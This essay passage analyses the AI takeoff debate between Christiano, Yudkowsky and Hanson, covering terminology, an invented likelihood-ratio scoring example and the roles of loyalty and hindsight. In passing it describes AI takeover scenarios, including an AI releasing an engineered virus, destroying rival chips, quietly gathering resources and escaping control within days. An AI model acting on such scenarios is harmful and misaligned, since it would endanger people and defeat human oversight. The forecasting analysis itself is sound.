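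The usual vocabulary makes it easy to confuse when powerful AI will arrive with how smoothly it will develop. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon (2024) complained that many people, including Raemon for a long time, took "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI would arrive later. Christiano's own views did not help readers separate the two ideas, because he had expected both a later arrival and smoother progress.

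Raemon thought a smooth takeoff might well reach superintelligence sooner than a sharp one, because developers would have useful AI helping them build better AI all along. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* notes that in its graphs the line for a "slow" takeoff is above the line for a "fast" one at every point. Other readers had the same graph in mind but found the names natural, because they called the steeper curve fast rather than the higher one.

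Raemon worried that policymakers would misunderstand the term and offered to bet that this would have significant consequences. The post also included a poll on replacements, such as "smooth" and "sharp", "soft" and "hard", and "predictable" and "unpredictable". None solved the whole problem. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and the first that was clearly superhuman, which can be short even when progress is smooth.

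That commenter supposed that world-transforming AI needs 3 × 10^33 training operations and superintelligence needs 10^34. If training compute grew smoothly at fourfold a year, developers would get from the first to the second in a little over ten months. The commenter thought a smooth, short takeoff before 2029 was fairly likely, and did not expect world economic growth to reach 25 percent a year before AI was very superhuman. This forecast fits the gradualist view that progress is smooth, but contradicts Christiano's view of how the economy would grow.

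Another commenter rejected opposites such as "slow" and "fast" because one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. This commenter preferred to estimate the time between two specified points, such as when senior officials realize that superhuman AI is coming and when AI systems could take over if they tried. The length of that period matters because governments would have to act within it.

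#### Economic power and physical power

A further proposal in the discussion distinguished economic takeoff from "atomic" takeoff, in which AI physically transforms the world. An AI might do this by releasing an engineered virus, destroying every computer chip that could run a rival, or building a structure around the sun. On this account, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to gain such power eventually, but disagree about whether the economy will take off first. Christiano thinks it probably will, while Yudkowsky thinks it might not, because a capable enough AI could act quickly or gather resources without attracting attention.

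The commenter then argued that smooth scaling, which people often cite in support of Christiano's view, does not support it and may even count against it. If companies can reliably improve their models, they may do so faster than customers can put each model to use. OpenAI's o1 was by some accounts at the level of a PhD student in many fields in 2024, but the commenter expected a better model to replace it before it had replaced much human labor. A smooth curve also doesn't show the point at which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy or the physical world.

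World output has kept growing at its usual rate since then, as the commenter's argument would suggest, but the rise in AI revenue shows that customers have adopted AI faster than the argument implied. Smooth scaling is therefore compatible with both pictures, and gradualists need evidence about adoption as well as benchmarks.

#### The same conflict, resolved in opposite ways

The arrival date and the shape of takeoff are separate questions, but a person's answer to one can change their answer to the other. The commenter who had pointed out the tension between a slow takeoff and human-level AI in 2030 saw no sign of the growth that would be needed for both to happen.

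Cotra, Christiano and the commenter all recognized a conflict between an early arrival and a slow takeoff. Cotra and Christiano responded mostly by considering an early arrival less likely, and the commenter mostly by considering a slow takeoff less likely, though the commenter says each of them adjusted both beliefs to some extent. They differed in which belief they had held more firmly, and the commenter had put more probability on existing methods needing only modest increases in compute. They could disagree without any of them being wrong about the economic data.

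### Three scorers and four facts

An invented example with illustrative numbers shows how much these choices can matter. Grace, Dan and Eve agree on four facts: AI revenue is above $100 billion a year, world output has not doubled within four years, AI won olympiad gold in 2025, and progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared. Each person gives every fact a likelihood ratio, with values above 1 favoring gradualism and values below 1 favoring a discontinuity.

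| Fact | Grace | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI revenue | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| No output doubling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Faster trend since reasoning models | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All four multiplied | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |

Yudkowsky said nothing about revenue, which Grace counts as a broad prediction, so she considers revenue strong evidence. She thinks it is too early for output to have doubled on either view, and that the olympiad result shows only that AI came early. She sees the faster trend as the kind of moderate acceleration that heavy investment should produce.

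Dan doesn't attribute a revenue forecast to someone who never made one. He thinks that if Christiano were right, AI this capable would already have raised growth. He takes the olympiad bet at face value because both men gave probabilities, and he sees the faster trend as a break that few gradualists had forecast. Eve thinks the real test will start when AI can do research alone, so none of the facts changes her view much.

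If Grace, Dan and Eve had all started at even odds, Grace would now give gradualism a 78 percent probability, Dan 17 percent and Eve 49 percent. Different starting beliefs could move them further apart.

The result depends most on whether the test has begun, because that choice affects all four facts. If Grace adopted Eve's position, her total would fall from 3.6 to 0.97, and if Dan did, his would rise from 0.2 to the same figure. Among the choices that affect a single fact, how to treat silence matters most. If Grace gave revenue a ratio of 1, her total would fall to 1.2, and if Dan gave it a ratio of 3, his would rise to 0.6, so neither would change sides. Grace and Dan differ on more than one fact, so settling only one would leave them disagreeing.

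Multiplying the ratios also assumes the facts are independent, which they are not. Better models helped produce the revenue, for example, so Grace may be counting some of the same progress twice. Without the faster trend, her total would be 3.

### Loyalty and hindsight

A less flattering explanation is that people choose a side first and then find reasons for it. There is some evidence for this. One commenter on the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky said they were "much more on Team Yud than Team Paul". Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson in their debate. Christiano suspected a double standard. Yudkowsky had scolded people for giving only a 50 percent chance to a Covid response as inept as the actual one, though that forecast is evidence against them by at most a factor of two. Yet Yudkowsky did not acknowledge a similar amount of evidence in Christiano's favor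 from AI revenue.

Scorers often give points to the other side, which they would rarely do if loyalty explained most of the disagreement. 1a3orn favored Hanson overall but gave Yudkowsky a clear win on Cyc. 1a3orn also dropped a planned section of suggestive evidence that fell just short of the review's standards, because including it might have looked like an attempt to influence the result. One reader gave Yudkowsky the point about sharing between AI systems but gave Hanson the point about accumulated human knowledge, which the review had left undecided. Elsewhere, someone defended Hanson's general view on compute and knowledge but declined to call his performance great, citing his support for Cyc and his belief in many separate modules.

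A commenter on *paulfchristiano's Shortform* is an even better test of whether loyalty explains the verdicts. The commenter thought that self-improving AI could escape control within a few days, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, but still credited Christiano with correctly predicting that weaker AI would change the world noticeably before AGI. The commenter also criticized Yudkowsky for not admitting that he had moved toward Christiano's view. The credit was probably premature in 2023, but loyalty to Yudkowsky would have produced an error in his favor. Even the member of "Team Yud" thought that Yudkowsky had mostly repeated old arguments and could have written a much more convincing rebuttal.

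Yudkowsky has also admitted underestimating how long AI would take to cross the human range, and Christiano has admitted misjudging how unusual his threshold was in economic history. Each man could concede his point and keep his main forecast, so these admissions are weaker evidence than Christiano's reported 40 percent for a slow takeoff. If that report is accurate, he kept his own definition after events had gone against it and lowered his confidence in his best-known prediction.

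Loyalty to a side may still affect which standard people choose for judging the debate. Gradualists tend to emphasize revenue, while defenders of the discontinuity view tend to say that the test hasn't started. A person could choose a standard for partisan reasons and then apply it honestly. The best check is whether people keep their standard when it counts against their own view, as Christiano seems to have done.

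Hindsight has a clearer effect on what people remember. After rereading the 2008 debate, 1a3orn concluded that its "recollected mythology" differed somewhat from the positions the two men had taken. For example, Yudkowsky remembered an argument about car design that 1a3orn could not find in the text. But faulty memory cannot explain why people who read the same passage about sharing between AI systems disagreed about which man was right. They had different ideas of what would count as sharing.

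### What agreement on terms could settle

Scorers could settle three of their differences by agreeing to name the version of each view they are scoring, choose a measure in advance, and record separately whether something came early and whether it came suddenly. A commenter on Raemon's post later suggested labeling each forecast twice, as "rapid" or "gradual" and as "soon" or "late". The olympiad result would then count as "soon" and would no longer be evidence for "rapid" unless it also broke a measured trend.

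If Dan, in the invented example, agreed with Grace that gold was only about the date and that it was too early for output to have doubled, his total would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The gap between their totals would shrink from a factor of 18 to 4.5, and most of the rest would come from the revenue forecast that Yudkowsky never made. They could agree on a rule for missing forecasts, but no rule can recover what Yudkowsky would have predicted. People who disagree now can avoid this problem by giving numerical forecasts for the next few years.

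Eve disagrees with both of them about the future. She expects AI that does research alone to behave differently from AI that helps people do it, and no definition can establish whether she is right. The same is true of Byrnes's belief that a different kind of AI will replace language models. If he is right, scorers have been measuring the wrong technology, but if language models go on to automate research themselves, the smooth progress he set aside will have been relevant.
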